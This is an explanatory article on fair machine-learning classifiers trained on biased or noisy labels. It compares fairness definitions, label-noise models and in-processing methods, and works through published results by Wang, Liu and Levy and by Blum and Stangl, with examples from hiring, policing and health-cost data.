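# Fair classifiers trained on biased labels: reductions, prejudice removers, and fair logistic and support-vector models compared

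## Fair classification and the ways training labels go wrong

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use binary classifiers, which have two possible outputs, to help decide whom to interview, lend to, treat or detain. A computer usually fits the rule to past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how classifiers treat different groups of people and how to make that treatment more equal. Most of its methods assume that the labels are correct, but labels are often wrong. When the errors fall systematically on one group, researchers call this label bias.

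Suppose an employer wants software to choose applicants for interview. Every past applicant has features X (education, experience, test scores), belongs to a group Z, either A or B, and has a label Y, which is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one. The classifier's prediction Ŷ is 1 if it selects the applicant. Ordinary training uses empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data from a family of candidates. The loss measures how far predictions are from labels. No rule is perfect, because two applicants with the same features can have different true labels. The rule with the lowest possible error on the true distribution is the Bayes-optimal classifier, and η is the chance that an applicant's true label differs from its prediction.

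### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose 1,000 people apply. Group B is the disadvantaged one, and its share of the population, r, is 0.2. A classifier produces these counts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified | 400 | 80 |
| Qualified and selected | 320 | 64 |
| Unqualified | 400 | 120 |
| Unqualified and selected | 40 | 6 |
| Share selected | 45% | 35% |
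| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, here 50% for A and 40% for B. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the classifier selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in both groups:

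P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B)

The classifier in the table fails it by ten percentage points. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = B)

Here it passes, since a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection in either group. Equalized odds adds the same demand for the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

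The classifier also fails this test, by five points, because it accepts unqualified members of A twice as often as unqualified members of B.

Demographic parity does not depend on the label Y, so an employer who distrusts the records has some reason to like it. One who believes that the base rates really differ may object that even a perfectly accurate classifier would violate it. Equal opportunity and equalized odds account for merit more closely by conditioning on Y, but anyone who computes them from bad records conditions on the wrong people.

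### Where in-processing methods intervene

Engineers can pursue any of these definitions at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by giving some applicants' records more weight than others (reweighing). Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and alters its predictions, for example with a lower cut-off score for one group. In-processing changes the training objective or the training algorithm. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, write the general problem in a form that covers much of this work:

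minimise the average of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the training data, subject to |F_A(f) − F_B(f)| ≤ δ

F is whichever rate the chosen definition equalises, and δ is the gap the designer will tolerate.

The main families differ in how they handle the constraint. The reductions approach converts the constrained problem into a sequence of ordinary weighted classification problems, which any standard learning algorithm can solve. Fairness penalties replace the hard limit with a term in the loss that grows with unfairness. The best-known example is the prejudice remover, a form of logistic regression that penalises the mutual information between prediction and group, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Linear constraints suit logistic regression and support vector machines, which score each case with a weighted sum of its features. The constraints replace the exact fairness condition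 with a simpler one on the weights, which keeps the optimisation easy. In all three families the loss compares predictions with recorded labels, so label errors affect them all, at least through the loss.

### Kinds of wrong labels

Let Y now be the clean label, meaning the correct one, and Ỹ the label on record. Two flip rates describe the errors:

ε+ = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1) and ε− = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0)

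Two rates describe how labels are corrupted, namely the share of truly positive cases recorded as negative and the share of truly negative cases recorded as positive. Models of label corruption differ mainly in what these rates may depend on.

| Kind of corruption | What the chance of a flip depends on | How it could arise in the hiring records |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Nothing | A clerk mistypes 5% of all outcomes |
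| Class-conditional | True label | Recruiters overlook 20% of qualified applicants and pass 5% of unqualified ones, in both groups |
| Group-dependent | True label and group | Recruiters overlook 10% of qualified applicants in A and 30% in B |
| One-sided, in one group | Only B's positives flip, at rate ν | Recruiters judge everyone correctly except a share ν of B's qualified applicants |
| Feature-dependent | The applicant's features | Recruiters misjudge people with foreign degrees or borderline scores |
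| Malicious | An adversary's choice | A dishonest clerk handles a random 5% of files and enters whatever label suits him |

Most of these noise models come from learning theory and don't consider group membership. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys them. Class-conditional models normally require the flip rates to satisfy ε+ + ε− < 1, though either rate alone may exceed one half. If the sum were 1, qualified and unqualified applicants would be equally likely to be recorded as "qualified", so the label would carry no information. The two standard models of feature-dependent noise are Massart and Tsybakov noise. Under Massart noise, the flip rate can vary from case to case but stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half. Under Tsybakov noise, it can come arbitrarily close to one half as long as such cases are rare, which fits mistakes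 that cluster around the borderline.

Malicious noise is milder when the adversary can change only labels. Empirical risk minimisation can then tolerate a corruption rate approaching one half, provided that some candidate rule fits the clean data perfectly. The tolerable rate is much lower if the adversary can replace the whole example, features included. Kearns and Li proved, in a theorem that Diochnos restates, that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 10% once such an adversary controls about 9% of the examples.

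Research on fairness has concentrated on the middle of the table. Wang and colleagues let ε+ and ε− differ between groups but assume that flips are random among people with the same group and true label. Their example is a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. The one-sided model is a special case, with ε+ = ν in group B and every other rate at zero. With ν = 0.25, 20 of B's 80 qualified applicants are recorded as unqualified, and the group's apparent base rate falls from 40% to 30%. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, inject exactly this corruption into their training data. The model is popular partly because a single number describes it. It also matches a common suspicion about how discrimination enters records, and Blum and Stangl proved that in this setting a fairness constraint can sometimes undo the damage.

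Two other defects can look like label bias but need separate treatment. In the first, examples are missing. An employer who recruits from a few universities may have hardly any records for group B, even if all of them are correct. Ceccon and colleagues vary this defect independently of label bias by deleting a share of the disadvantaged group's training examples. They conclude that under-representation contributes less to discrimination than researchers usually assume, while label bias can contribute far more, especially in combination with features that reveal group membership. In the second defect, the label is right but the group attribute is wrong, as when the file lists a member of B as a member of A. This error distorts the comparison between groups without changing the target that the classifier learns to predict, and it requires different remedies.

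### Arrests and health costs

Courts in the United States use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but the data behind the tools record arrests. An offender whom the police never arrest therefore gets a negative label when the true label is positive. This error usually helps the person mislabeled, whereas a false negative in hiring harms the applicant. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, measured how often this happens for violent crime, using incidents with a single victim and a single offender that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. If each incident without an arrest counts as a flipped label, ε+ is 0.44 for White offenders and 0.58 for Black offenders. Both rates are probably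 too low for crime as a whole, because the data exclude unreported crimes.

The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for rape (27% against 25%). Much of it came from geography. Police made arrests in 26% of recorded simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. A model with one flip rate per group would reproduce the statewide totals but be wrong about both areas, so the group-dependent model is at best an approximation here and the feature-dependent model is more accurate.

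The direction of the error also varies by offence. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compares police records with speeds measured from the phones of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. It reports that minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to receive a citation than White drivers travelling at the same speed. Police records therefore miss White speeders more often, whereas for robbery and assault they miss Black offenders more often. Anyone correcting for label bias in police data needs to know which offence a label represents before deciding which group's labels to distrust.

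In the health case, the training label was medical cost, a seemingly harmless proxy for illness. Many American health systems use commercial software to find candidates for programmes of extra care for patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, reasoning that sicker people cost more. They do, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a result, at the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues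 simulated a corrected list by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The case fits the flip-rate models only loosely, because cost is continuous and no one flipped any labels. It does isolate the label as the cause, since the same team trained new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the target. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the label and 26.7% with chronic conditions.

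### Clean and corrupted evaluation

The hospital software's bias appeared only when its scores were compared with a measure of illness. A developer who checked the scores against the software's own label, cost, would have found nothing wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a given score meant roughly the same cost in either group. The same problem arises when researchers compare fairness methods by holding back part of a biased dataset as a test set, because the test labels contain the errors that the methods are supposed to withstand.

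Symmetric label noise flips every label with the same probability e. A classifier with true error rate R then disagrees with the recorded labels at the rate e + (1 − 2e)R. When e is below one half, this rate rises with R, so with enough test data the more accurate classifier still gets the better score. This reasoning fails when the flip rate differs between groups. If e = 0 in group A and e = 0.3 in group B, a mistake about a member of B adds only 0.4 times as much to the measured error as a mistake about a member of A, so a method that sacrifices accuracy on B will look better than it is.

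One-sided label flips can reverse the accuracy ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 100 applicants from group B hold a certain certificate and 70 of them are qualified. The best rule for certificate holders is to select them all, which is wrong for 30% of them (η = 0.3). Now suppose recruiters wrongly record 40% of the qualified applicants as unqualified (ν = 0.4). The records then show 42 qualified and 58 unqualified applicants. Rejecting everyone scores 58% on these records and selecting everyone scores 42%, whereas on clean labels they score 30% and 70%. The ranking reverses whenever (1 − η)(1 − ν) falls below one half, and a larger test set makes the wrong ranking more certain. Fairness measurements are also distorted, because the recorded positives differ from the actual positives.

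Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show such reversals between models with different inputs. In their simulation, arrests depend both on behaviour and on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. A model that used past arrests and neighbourhood always predicted future arrests better than one that used past arrests alone. Yet when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour, the larger model was worse at predicting behaviour. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably offended less, but the larger model gives that person the higher risk score. They also trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data, released by Obermeyer's team. The model without past spending and demographic variables identified more of the patients with serious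 needs at every programme size. Neither exercise compares fairness methods, but a fairness constraint also changes which patterns a model can use, and scores on the proxy are just as unreliable for judging whether that change helped.

Experimenters usually avoid the problem by taking a dataset they treat as correct and corrupting only the training labels, leaving the test labels unchanged. Ceccon and colleagues do this with seven datasets, but also corrupt the labels in the validation data, which is used to choose a model's settings, because a real developer would have no clean labels there either. The comparison is fair to the extent that the original labels are correct. One of the seven datasets is COMPAS, a standard benchmark of criminal records from Florida, whose labels for reoffending record arrests rather than reoffending itself.

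## How wrong labels distort the measurement of fairness

An auditor who has only the recorded labels can compute a "true positive rate" only over everyone recorded as positive, including people who are truly negative. If label errors depend only on the true label and the group, each group's measured true and false positive rates are weighted averages of its actual true and false positive rates.

### Measured rates as mixtures

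Take a single group with base rate p, and define two weights:

w1 = P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1) and w0 = P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 0)

Here w1 is the chance that a recorded positive is truly positive, and w0 is the chance that a recorded negative is truly positive. In the hiring example, a share w1 of the applicants listed as qualified really are qualified. The flips ignored features, so these people are a random sample of the group's qualified applicants, and the classifier selects them at its usual true positive rate (TPR). It selects the rest of the list at its false positive rate (FPR). The same argument applies to the applicants listed as unqualified, which gives:

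measured TPR = w1·TPR + (1 − w1)·FPR

measured FPR = w0·TPR + (1 − w0)·FPR

The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

w1 = p(1 − ε+) / [p(1 − ε+) + (1 − p)ε−]

w0 = pε+ / [pε+ + (1 − p)(1 − ε−)]

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, wrote error rates on contaminated data as mixtures of this kind. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derived the weights from the flip rates and the base rate. Demographic parity needs no correction for wrong labels because it does not depend on labels.

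Subtracting one mixture from the other gives:

measured TPR − measured FPR = (w1 − w0)(TPR − FPR)

As long as ε+ + ε− < 1, the factor w1 − w0 is positive and at most 1. Label noise therefore makes an informative classifier look worse at telling the two classes apart. The measured TPR is correct only if w1 = 1, meaning no recorded positives are actually negative, or if TPR = FPR, meaning the classifier is no better than guessing. The measured FPR is correct only if w0 = 0 or TPR = FPR.

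An auditor who knows the weights can recover the true rates:

TPR = [(1 − w0)·measured TPR − (1 − w1)·measured FPR] / (w1 − w0)

FPR = [w1·measured FPR − w0·measured TPR] / (w1 − w0)

The division magnifies sampling error. With w1 = 0.7 and w0 = 0.3, an error of one percentage point in each measured rate can produce an error of up to 2.5 points in the corrected TPR.

An auditor can rank classifiers within one group by balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, without correcting for label noise. Menon and colleagues proved that noise of this kind only rescales and shifts balanced error, so the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the recorded labels also has the lowest on clean labels. They also showed that balanced error is essentially the only common type of error measure with this property under arbitrary contamination. The property does not help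 an auditor compare two groups with different noise, because the noise rescales each group's error differently.

### A fair classifier that looks unfair

Suppose groups A and B both have a base rate of 0.5, and a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in each. It satisfies all three definitions of fairness. The records for A are correct. B has 1,000 members, 500 of them qualified, and the classifier selects 400 of the qualified members and 100 of the unqualified ones.

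If recruiters mislabel 40% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified, 200 people get the wrong label, and the classifier selects 160 of them. This leaves 300 applicants labeled qualified, with 240 selected, so the measured TPR is still 0.8. The number labeled unqualified grows to 700, with 260 selected, so the measured FPR rises to 0.37. If clerks instead flip 30% of all B's labels at random, both measured rates change.

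| | A, correct records | B, 40% of positives flipped | B, 30% of all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| w0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Measured TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Measured FPR | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The classifier is picking out qualified members of B whom the recruiters overlooked, but an auditor would conclude that it favours unqualified ones. A designer who acts on that finding can harm qualified members of B. With 40% of B's positives flipped, even a perfect classifier has a measured FPR of 0.29 in B. To match A's 0.20, a classifier that never selects an unqualified member of B would have to reject 30% of the qualified ones.

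### Wang, Liu and Levy's theorems

Wang and colleagues examined the effect of imposing fairness when training on such records. In their Theorem 1, the two groups have identical distributions of features and true labels. A's labels are correct, and B's are flipped symmetrically at a rate e > 0. They conclude that a classifier with equal measured TPRs must then be uninformative, meaning that its TPR equals its FPR.

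A classifier that does not use group membership has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, because the groups are identical. By the mixture formula, its measured TPR is TPR in A and w1·TPR + (1 − w1)·FPR in B. If the two measured rates are equal, then (1 − w1)(TPR − FPR) = 0. Symmetric flips put some negatives among B's recorded positives, so w1 < 1 and TPR must equal FPR.

Allowing a small gap δ barely helps, because the difference between TPR and FPR can then be at most δ/(1 − w1). With a base rate of 0.5, 30% symmetric label flips and δ = 0.02, the difference is less than seven percentage points.

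The theorem depends on two conditions. First, the noise must turn some negatives into recorded positives. If only B's positives flip, w1 = 1 and the constraint does no harm. Second, the classifier must ignore group membership. A classifier that uses it can satisfy the constraint on the records in the table's last column while selecting 62% of A's qualified applicants and 80% of B's, an unfair gap of 18 percentage points.

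The paper also gives a small example with 500 records, in which one feature perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people, but 70% of group B's unqualified members are mislabeled as qualified. Wang and colleagues say the best rule with equal measured TPRs ignores this feature and makes 250 errors against the recorded labels. Selecting everyone also equalizes the measured TPRs and makes only 110 errors, so their rule is not the best. The example still supports the theorem because both rules are uninformative and wrong about half of group A, whose labels are correct. A test on census data, with noise only in the women's labels, gave a similar result.

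Theorems 2 and 3 concern equalized odds. Theorem 2 holds that if the flip rates are the same in both groups, equalized odds on the records guarantees equal TPRs on the clean labels. Theorem 3 covers flip rates that differ. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds on the records, then the theorem gives its true violations as:

|TPR_A − TPR_B| = |measured TPR − measured FPR| · |ε+_A − ε+_B|

|FPR_A − FPR_B| = |measured TPR − measured FPR| · |ε−_A − ε−_B|

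Wang and colleagues conclude that an informative classifier cannot satisfy equalized odds on both the recorded labels and the clean labels when the groups' flip rates differ.

### The error in Lemma 1

Theorems 2 and 3 rest on the paper's Lemma 1, which states that in each group:

TPR = (1 − ε+)·measured TPR + ε+·measured FPR

FPR = ε−·measured TPR + (1 − ε−)·measured FPR

This claim is false under the paper's own noise model. The proof assumes that once the recorded label is known, the prediction is independent of the true label. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the classifier learned only from recorded labels. But the classifier also uses each applicant's features, which carry information about the true label even when the recorded label is known. Among applicants recorded as unqualified, a good classifier therefore selects the truly qualified ones more often than the unqualified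 ones.

A perfect classifier is a counterexample to Lemma 1. When 40% of B's positives are flipped, this classifier has a measured TPR of 1 and a measured FPR of 0.29. The lemma converts these into a true TPR of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.71, when the true value is 1. It mixes the rates a second time instead of undoing the first mixing. Wang and colleagues describe the lemma as an extension of a proposition by Menon and colleagues, but in that proposition the measured rates are mixtures of the true ones, not the reverse.

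With ε+ + ε− < 1, the lemma holds under this noise model only if there is no noise or the classifier is uninformative. Its independence assumption also fits one other case, where a model has memorised its training labels and predicts on those same examples. The mixture formulas fail in that case because the predictions follow the label errors. An auditor should therefore apply the formulas to records not used in training.

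Theorem 1 survives, because the proof above does not use the lemma. Theorem 2 needs an extra condition. The weights w1 and w0 depend on the base rate as well as the flip rates, so equal flip rates suffice only if the base rates are also equal. Suppose 10% of labels flip in both groups, and the base rate is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. A classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in each group then has these measured rates:

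| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured TPR | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Measured FPR | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Matching B's measured rates to A's would require a true TPR of 0.96 and a true FPR of 0.24 in B. The classifier would then satisfy equalized odds on the recorded labels but miss equal opportunity on the true labels by 16 percentage points. Since unequal base rates are common, a developer cannot ignore label noise merely because it affects both groups equally.

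Unequal noise can hide unfairness, as Theorem 3 states, but the theorem's formulas are wrong. In the earlier example, both base rates are 0.5 and 40% of B's positives flip. If a classifier has a measured TPR of 0.8 and a measured FPR of 0.3 in both groups, the formulas give a 20-point gap in true TPR and no gap in true FPR. The true TPR is actually 0.8 in both groups, while the true FPR is 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B, so the 20-point gap is in FPR rather than TPR.

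A classifier can sometimes satisfy equalized odds on both the recorded and the clean labels. Suppose group A has a base rate of 0.5 and flip rates of 10% in both directions, while group B has a base rate of 0.3, with 25% of its positives recorded as negative and 3.6% of its negatives recorded as positive. In both groups w1 = 0.9 and w0 = 0.1, so if the groups have equal true-positive and false-positive rates on the recorded labels, they also have equal rates on the clean labels. But if the base rates are equal and the flip rates differ, an informative classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels must violate it on the clean ones. The corrected fairness constraints that Wang and colleagues propose for training also use Lemma 1, so they contain the same error.

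### When the errors depend on features

The mixture formulas assume that the mislabeled people are typical of their true class. Recruiters may instead overlook borderline candidates, whom a classifier is also more likely to reject. Let h be the share of mislabeled positives that the classifier selects. If only positives flip, at rate ν, then:

measured FPR = w0·h + (1 − w0)·FPR

TPR = (1 − ν)·measured TPR + ν·h

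In the running example, suppose the classifier selects 120 of the 200 overlooked applicants instead of 160, but still selects 400 of B's 500 qualified applicants. It then selects 280 of the 300 applicants recorded as qualified, so the measured TPR is 93%, although the true TPR is 80%. Equal opportunity can no longer be checked from the records, even though every recorded positive is correct.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how much an auditor can learn without knowing which people are mislabeled. They applied their method to the COMPAS risk scores, treating the arrest records of Black defendants as correct and assuming that some White defendants reoffended without being caught. If these hidden reoffenders made up 12% of White defendants, the two groups would have the same reoffending rate. In that case, the disparities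 in error rates would grow under most assumptions about which White defendants were the hidden reoffenders.

A common measure of a risk score is the chance that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender. Based on the records, this was about 0.69 for both races. With 12% hidden reoffenders, the true figure for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. With 5%, it could be from 0.63 to 0.76. Fogliato and colleagues consider the extremes unlikely because they would occur only if the hidden reoffenders all had very low scores or all had very high scores.

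Label errors can also create an appearance of bias. On sentencing data from Pennsylvania, the paper's own risk score appeared biased because White and Black offenders with the same score had different rearrest rates. The difference would no longer be statistically detectable if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest and were distributed suitably across the scores. An error in this direction is consistent with evidence the paper cites that police arrest Black offenders disproportionately often for drug offences. It has less support for violent crimes, where the limited evidence the paper cites suggests that unequal law enforcement is not a major factor in arrests.

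### How each criterion reacts in training

Label errors in training change both what the fairness constraint measures and which decisions look accurate or profitable. Liao and Naghizadeh separate these effects in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2023). They model a firm that sets a cut-off score for each group. The firm gains from each qualified person it accepts and loses from each unqualified one, and it may have to equalise selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates across groups.

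Suppose that a share ν of group B's positives are mislabeled as negatives. If the firm chooses cut-offs that satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity on the biased labels, they also satisfy that criterion on clean data, but cut-offs chosen to equalize false positive rates no longer equalize them on clean data. This agrees with the mixture formulas, since w1 = 1 and w0 > 0. Even when a criterion holds exactly on clean data, the label errors make the decisions worse by raising the cut-offs. Without a fairness constraint, the errors raise only B's cut-off. A constraint links the two groups' cut-offs, so the errors raise both, and under demographic parity or equal opportunity the firm's profit falls. When B's base rate is low enough, small amounts of bias move B's cut-off more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity.

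The opposite error, recording some of A's negatives as positives, doesn't affect demographic parity or equal FPRs but generally breaks equal opportunity. Either kind of error can break equalized odds, because it requires both equal TPRs and equal FPRs.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested these predictions by flipping labels in data they treated as correct. On FICO credit scores, they cut the estimated repayment probabilities of Black borrowers by up to half. A lender with no fairness constraint stopped lending to Black applicants at fairly low levels of bias, but every fairness constraint prevented this. Under the constraint meant to equalise false positive rates, the gap in those rates rose from under 0.01 to about 0.04.

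They also trained logistic regression with the exponentiated gradient algorithm on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The extended version of *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reports how fast the violation of each criterion grew with the flip probability:

| Criterion imposed | High-earning women flipped to negative | Low-earning men flipped to positive | Both |
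|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.572 |
| Equal FPRs | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.101 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.556 |

A slope of 0.544 means that flipping half the low-earning men's labels adds about 27 percentage points to the TPR gap. Flipping high-earning women's labels had a much smaller effect, probably because the data include few such women, which keeps w0 low. On a German credit dataset, where people under 30 were the disadvantaged group, flipping that group's positive labels had a larger effect on equal FPRs, with a slope of 0.187. Contrary to the theory, flipping the older group's negative labels hardly affected equal opportunity, with a slope of 0.007. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that the older group had few negatives to flip and that both groups' TPRs were already high, at 0.92 and 0.85, leaving little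 room for change.

Errors in the features affect the fairness criteria differently from errors in the labels. Suppose the training data understate the test scores of group B, but the firm later applies its cut-offs to correct scores. A cut-off that selects 30% of B on the understated scores will then select more than 30%, so demographic parity fails even though no label is wrong. Equal opportunity still holds if the errors affect only unqualified members of B, and equal FPRs still hold if they affect only qualified members. In a simulation, Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the estimated average score of B's qualified members by up to 20%. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both failed. Equal FPRs held, although they are the criterion most vulnerable to flipping B's positive labels.

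## When a fairness constraint corrects biased labels and when it fails

A fairness constraint ties a classifier's decisions for a group with unreliable labels to its decisions for a group with reliable ones. This can stop the classifier from acting on the label errors, but it can also spread the harm from the errors to the other group. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, found conditions under which constrained training on biased labels yields the Bayes-optimal classifier for the clean distribution. They call this recovery.

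### Blum and Stangl's model

In the hiring example, the model has two kinds of applicant. Those with strong files are qualified with probability 1 − η, and those with weak files with probability η, which is below one half. The Bayes-optimal rule selects everyone with a strong file. What makes a file strong may differ between groups A and B, and the classifier can use group membership. If one rule suited both groups, an employer could learn it from A's correct records.

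The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The same share s of each group has strong files, and η is the same in both groups. Their base rates are therefore equal, at p = s(1 − η) + (1 − s)η.
- η is uniform, so no strong file is stronger than another.
- The bias strikes members of B at random among those with the same true label, whatever their features.
- Training data are unlimited, and the learner finds the rule with the fewest recorded errors among those that satisfy the constraint.

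A's records are complete and correct, but B's can have two defects. Some people may be missing, because a qualified member stays in the data with probability β+ and an unqualified member with probability β−. Recruiters then record a share ν of the remaining qualified members as unqualified. Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates.

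### An example of recovery

Suppose 900 people apply, a third of them from group B (r = 1/3). Half of each group has strong files, η is 0.2, no applicants are missing from the data, and recruiters mislabel half of B's qualified applicants as unqualified (ν = 0.5).

| | A, strong files | A, weak files | B, strong files | B, weak files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Qualified | 240 | 60 | 120 | 30 |
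| Recorded as qualified | 240 | 60 | 60 | 15 |

Most of B's strong files now carry a negative label, so ordinary training rejects the whole group:

| Rule | Errors on recorded labels | Errors on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Select strong files in both groups | 225 | 180 |
| Select strong files in A, nobody in B | 195 | 270 |
| Select nobody | 375 | 450 |
| Select everybody | 525 | 450 |

Equal opportunity rules out the biased choice because its true positive rate is 80% in A and zero in B. It still allows the Bayes-optimal rule, which selects 240 of the 300 people recorded as qualified in A and 60 of the 75 in B, or 80% in both cases. An employer could still reject all of B only by also rejecting all of A, which would produce far too many errors on A's correct labels. The constraint raises the number of training errors from 195 to 225 but lowers the number of errors on the true labels from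 270 to 180.

### The theorem and its proof

Blum and Stangl's Theorem 4.1 states that training under equal opportunity recovers the Bayes-optimal rule if two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β+ − ηβ−] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β− − η(1 − 2ν)β+] > 0

The two inequalities mean that the Bayes-optimal rule makes fewer errors on the records than selecting nobody (the upper inequality) or selecting everybody (the lower one).

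The proof first shows that the Bayes-optimal rule passes the fairness test on the biased records. Omissions and flips affect B's qualified members at random, so those still recorded as qualified are a representative sample. The proof then shows that only two other rules need to be compared with the Bayes-optimal one. For any given true positive rate, a rule makes the fewest recorded errors by selecting strong files before weak ones, since strong files are more often recorded as positive. The candidates are therefore rules that select some of the strong files and no weak ones, or all of the strong files and some of the weak ones. Equal opportunity keeps both groups at the same point in this sequence. The number of recorded errors changes linearly within each of these two ranges, so the minimum lies at an endpoint, where the rule selects nobody, exactly the strong files, or everybody.

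If no one is missing, the lower inequality always holds and the upper one simplifies to:

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

In the example, the left side exceeds the right by about 0.33. Without a fairness constraint, the corresponding condition is 1 − 2η > 2ν(1 − η), so equal opportunity has the same effect as reducing the flip rate from ν to rν. Unconstrained training decides how to classify B's strong files from B's records alone. The constraint makes the learner decide for both groups' strong files together, and A's correct labels outweigh B's wrong ones.

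The next table gives the flip rate below which training recovers the right rule. "Any" means any rate below 1.

| η | No constraint | Equal opportunity, r = 1/2 | Equal opportunity, r = 1/3 | Equal opportunity, r = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.89 | Any | Any |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | Any | Any |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.86 | Any |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Omitting people from the data has little effect on when equal opportunity works. Whatever the rates of omission and flipping, it works for every η below 1/4 if B makes up at most a third of the population, and for every η below 1/3 if B makes up at most a quarter.

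Beyond the limit, the constraint can increase errors on clean labels. With 1,000 applicants, half of them from B, η = 0.4 and ν = 0.5, the left side of the simplified condition falls short by 0.1. Selecting nobody makes 375 errors on the records and the Bayes-optimal rule makes 425, so the constrained learner rejects every applicant in both groups. It makes 500 errors on clean labels, while an unconstrained learner would reject everyone in B but not everyone in A and make 450.

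### Equalized odds and reweighing

Equalized odds fails to recover the right rule if any labels are flipped. In the 900-person example, the Bayes-optimal rule has a false positive rate of 20% in A. In B, 60 qualified people with strong files are recorded as unqualified, which raises the measured rate to 40%. Because the two rates differ, the constraint excludes this rule, even though it is the one the employer wants. If people are missing but no labels are wrong, equalized odds succeeds under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

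A fairness constraint that fails to recover the Bayes-optimal rule can still reduce errors, but Blum and Stangl's yes-or-no criterion doesn't count this. If the learner may select a random fraction of each category of file, the best rule under equalized odds in the example still selects B's strong files, but it makes worse decisions about A until A's false positive rate also reaches 40%. It rejects 20 of A's strong files and accepts 80 of A's weak ones. This rule makes 240 errors on clean labels, compared with 180 for the Bayes-optimal rule and 270 for unconstrained training.

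Reweighing repairs the records instead of constraining the classifier. The employer multiplies the weight of every recorded positive in B by a factor Z, chosen so that the ratio of positives to negatives matches A's:

Z = [1 − p(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − p)]

Here Z = 3, because A has 300 positives and 300 negatives while B has 75 positives and 225 negatives. The employer can compute Z from the records without knowing ν. With this weighting, B's strong files have a positive weight of 180 and a negative weight of 90, and its weak files have 45 and 135, so ordinary training selects the strong files and rejects the weak ones. Any factor between 1.5 and 9 would give the same result.

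Blum and Stangl prove that reweighing always recovers the right rule when flipped labels are the only defect. The size of group B does not matter, so reweighing also succeeds in the 1,000-person example where equal opportunity rejects everyone. Z is again 3 in that example, but the range of factors that work is narrower, from 2.3 to 4.

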